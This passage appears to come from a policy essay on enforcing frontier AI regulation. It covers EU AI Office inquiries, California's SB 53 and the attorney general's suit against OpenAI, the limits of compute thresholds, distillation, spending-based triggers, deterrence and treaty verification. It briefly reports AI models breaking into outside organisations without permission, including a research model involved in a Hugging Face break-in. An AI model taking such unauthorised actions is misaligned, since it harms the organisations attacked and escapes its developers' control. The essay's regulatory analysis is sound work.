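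Outside auditors can examine a company in more depth than most officials could, but the company usually chooses and pays them. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, compares this with the credit rating agencies that gave top ratings to risky mortgage securities before the financial crisis while being paid by the banks selling them. Lorica would prefer something closer to Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation that tests products against independent standards. Alternatively, the authority could assign the auditors and charge the developers for them.

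### Enforcement so far

The European Union has apparently not yet fined a developer for breaching the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, though it has asked many questions. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). According to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026), the office can evaluate a model even before release.

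The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for companies whose models pose a systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

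The office has also questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic about a model that got into three outside organisations without permission. It had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Legal experts understandably disagree about whether the Act applies, since it exempts research before a model reaches the market, and most of the activity at Hugging Face came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell.

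Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to a report that OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act. Either way, the EU depended on the company to disclose the break-in.

California's SB 53, which applied from training onward, was in force but did not help much with the break-in. State officials said the incident did not meet the law's threshold for a report (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which once opposed the law, has since asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

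The attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on older laws. He opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in August and served a subpoena on September 29 (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). His lawsuit in November cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, and its caption does not mention SB 53. A public nuisance is a condition that harms or endangers the community, such as factory pollution in a river, and a court can order whoever is responsible to end it. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and of knowingly developing and testing models without adequate safeguards.

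If the state wins, a court could restrict how OpenAI trains and tests its models without any new AI statute. But the state sued four months after the break-in, when it could point to a company that had been attacked. It would have had a much weaker case over badly guarded weights that nobody had yet stolen. This weakens any argument that the suit proves existing law is enough, which supporters of regulating only use might make.

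*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, says that under the law the government trusts companies to manage risks but has the power to check their claims. It concludes that California needs fuller reports of serious incidents and a stronger system for evaluating models.

### Why compute thresholds lose accuracy

A compute threshold works best when dangerous models need far more computation than harmless ones. Better algorithms weaken the link between computation and danger. Suppose new methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years, below even the European threshold.

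In early 2025 Caputo thought that bigger pretraining runs might soon stop producing much better models, but noted that others disagreed. If improvements come more from other methods, the size of a pretraining run becomes a worse predictor of what the model can do.

A second problem is that reinforcement learning can make a small model highly capable without pushing it over a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model released in September 2024. It beat many leading models at coding, yet it almost certainly fell below the threshold in SB 1047. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), but which operations count is still open to argument. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25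 operations to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 to generate artificial training data for it, the model crosses 10^26 only if generating the data counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether to count work that a developer repeats after a run crashes.

Models like o1 also do better when they have more time to work on a question. This extra computation happens during use and doesn't change the weights, so a threshold on training compute doesn't count it.

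Distillation means training one model on a stronger model's outputs. Suppose a company collects 10 billion pieces of text from a leading model and trains a model with 17 billion weights on them. That takes about 10^21 operations, as much as the man's fine-tune. The new model may pick up a skill that took the leading model's developer far more computation to produce, though it will not match the original at everything.

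In early 2025 OpenAI accused DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, of distilling its models, and in September 2026 the US government alleged that Chinese companies had distilled models on a large scale. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much distillation has helped the accused companies, because those companies also do their own research.

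The developer of the original model is best placed to notice distillation, because it can see the unusual volume of questions. A regulator watching data centres would probably miss it. Outsiders need access to the original model to distil it, so distillation is a reason to regulate deployment as well as training.

Thresholds will increasingly miss dangerous models and cover ordinary ones. JD Supra, a site where law firms publish commentary, cites a projection of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by the beginning of 2030. California must review SB 53's definitions every year, which should help. A threshold is still useful for deciding which companies to look at first, as long as officials do not assume that models below it are safe.

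### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would attach the duties to the company, so nobody would need to decide whether a fine-tuned model was a new one. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Spending is easier to check than training operations because large companies already keep accounts. A covered developer might have to disclose at regular intervals any major new capability it had discovered in a model it was training, storing or deploying.

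The approach also covers dangers that do not come from any single model. For example, a company might let a spy steal a training method that a foreign government could use to build its own system.

A company could try to avoid regulation by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this tactic, for instance by treating banks under common control as one. An attempt would also be fairly obvious because there are so few leading developers.

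A company that spends less is a harder problem, because at the rental price assumed above it could do a 10^26 run for $139 million and stay far below the spending trigger. A legislature could fix this by covering any developer that crosses either that trigger or a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider this combination.

Neither trigger covers the man at home or someone who has stolen a finished model. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that regulating the largest companies will no longer be enough if highly dangerous capabilities spread widely, and that they don't have a very good answer. They write that strict limits on possessing powerful models might then be necessary, but would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation. They are more confident about investing heavily in defences for critical infrastructure.

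### The evidence each trigger needs

Deployment is much easier to prove than training, because a developer has to tell people about a product to sell it. An official can open an account, test the model and save its answers. If training triggers the duties, the developer holds most of the evidence.

| What the authority must prove | Deployment trigger | Training trigger based on compute | Training trigger based on capability |
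|---|---|---|---|
| The event happened | Officials can use or download the model | Chip, power and billing records | Test results, usually held by the developer |
| Who was responsible | The seller, unless someone published the weights anonymously | Whoever owned or rented the chips | The same, plus proof of which run produced the model |
| When it happened | The release date | Dated logs | Often only the date of the first test that revealed it |

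This is a good reason to base the initial duty on compute, despite its faults. The law can then require the developer to keep logs, save test results and give inspectors access, which makes a later case about capability easier to prove. If capability alone triggered the duty, the authority would depend on tests that the developer has reason to avoid.

### Deterrence and relocation

A company that expects to be caught may obey a rule even if inspectors rarely visit. If skipping a security upgrade saves a company $50 million and the authority has a one-in-five chance of finding out, the fine would have to exceed $250 million to make skipping it unprofitable on average. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far too low to deter this company alone. Europe's maximum of 3% of turnover could reach $600 million for a company with $20 billion in sales. Bad publicity and lawsuits add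 to the cost in both places, and a recall could hurt more than a fine, but only if the company has a product on the market.

Raising the chance of detection would help as much as raising the fine. If the authority caught four violators in five, a fine of $62.5 million would have the same effect as a fine of $250 million if it caught one in five. Neither measure would deter someone who wants to cause an epidemic and is prepared to die or go to prison.

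Companies might respond to strict rules by training abroad. European law partly prevents this because it covers foreign companies that supply the European market, but it does not stop a company that never intends to sell there. A national law could also bind a country's own developers wherever they train, so a developer would have to move its headquarters and much of its staff to escape it.

Controls on chip exports only partly limit where a large run can happen. Caputo describes an American rule of January 2025 that would have limited most countries to 50,000 advanced chips unless buyers met strict security requirements. A country at that limit could still have finished a 10^26 run in about 58 days, using chips like those in the example. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025.

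### Verifying an international agreement

A treaty would reduce the incentive to relocate to another country if governments could check one another's compliance. This would be easiest for large training runs. Very few companies make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could compare sales records with the chips they count in data centres. Satellites can detect large buildings, cooling equipment and power lines.

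The same chips can train a model or run a finished one, and the law might allow only the second. Inspectors would need logs or chip-based records to tell which was happening, and a government would hesitate to show a rival any records that could reveal how its best models work.

A government that hid 3,000 chips would need about 2.6 years for a 10^26 run, which would give spies and whistleblowers plenty of time to expose it. But if better methods cut the necessary computation by two-thirds a year, then in three years the same chips could reach the same capability in about five weeks. A treaty that limited training for decades would therefore need steadily lower thresholds and more intrusive inspections. Nuclear inspectors face less of this difficulty because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not shrink every year.

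No such system exists for AI, and building one would probably take years even if the United States and China agreed to it. Until then, a treaty could require notice of very large training runs, which each side could partly verify by using satellites and tracking chip sales, but a ban would rest largely on trust.

### Duties that are enforceable now

Governments can already enforce duties on the few companies that carry out the largest training runs. These duties can include notice of each run, adequate containment, protection of the weights, prompt incident reports and tests on a fixed schedule. An inspector can check each duty against records, and a missing record can itself be a violation. Lorica, who is cautious about new regulation, considers security during training the least controversial proposal and thinks such measures are easier to enforce than broader limits on development.

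The main shortage is of staff who understand these systems, and Lorica expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough of them. This is a nuisance for an authority that receives notices but a serious problem for one that must approve every run, since a shortage of reviewers would stop safe training along with dangerous training. Legislators who want to require permission should therefore require it only for runs that follow a serious warning until the authority has enough staff to review more.

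Enforcement against small fine-tunes will have to rely on ordinary police work. Officers may find a dangerous model because its maker posts it online, tries to buy a pathogen or confides in someone who reports him. Making it an offence to train such a model is still worthwhile, because police can then arrest the maker at that point instead of waiting until he is closer to an attack.
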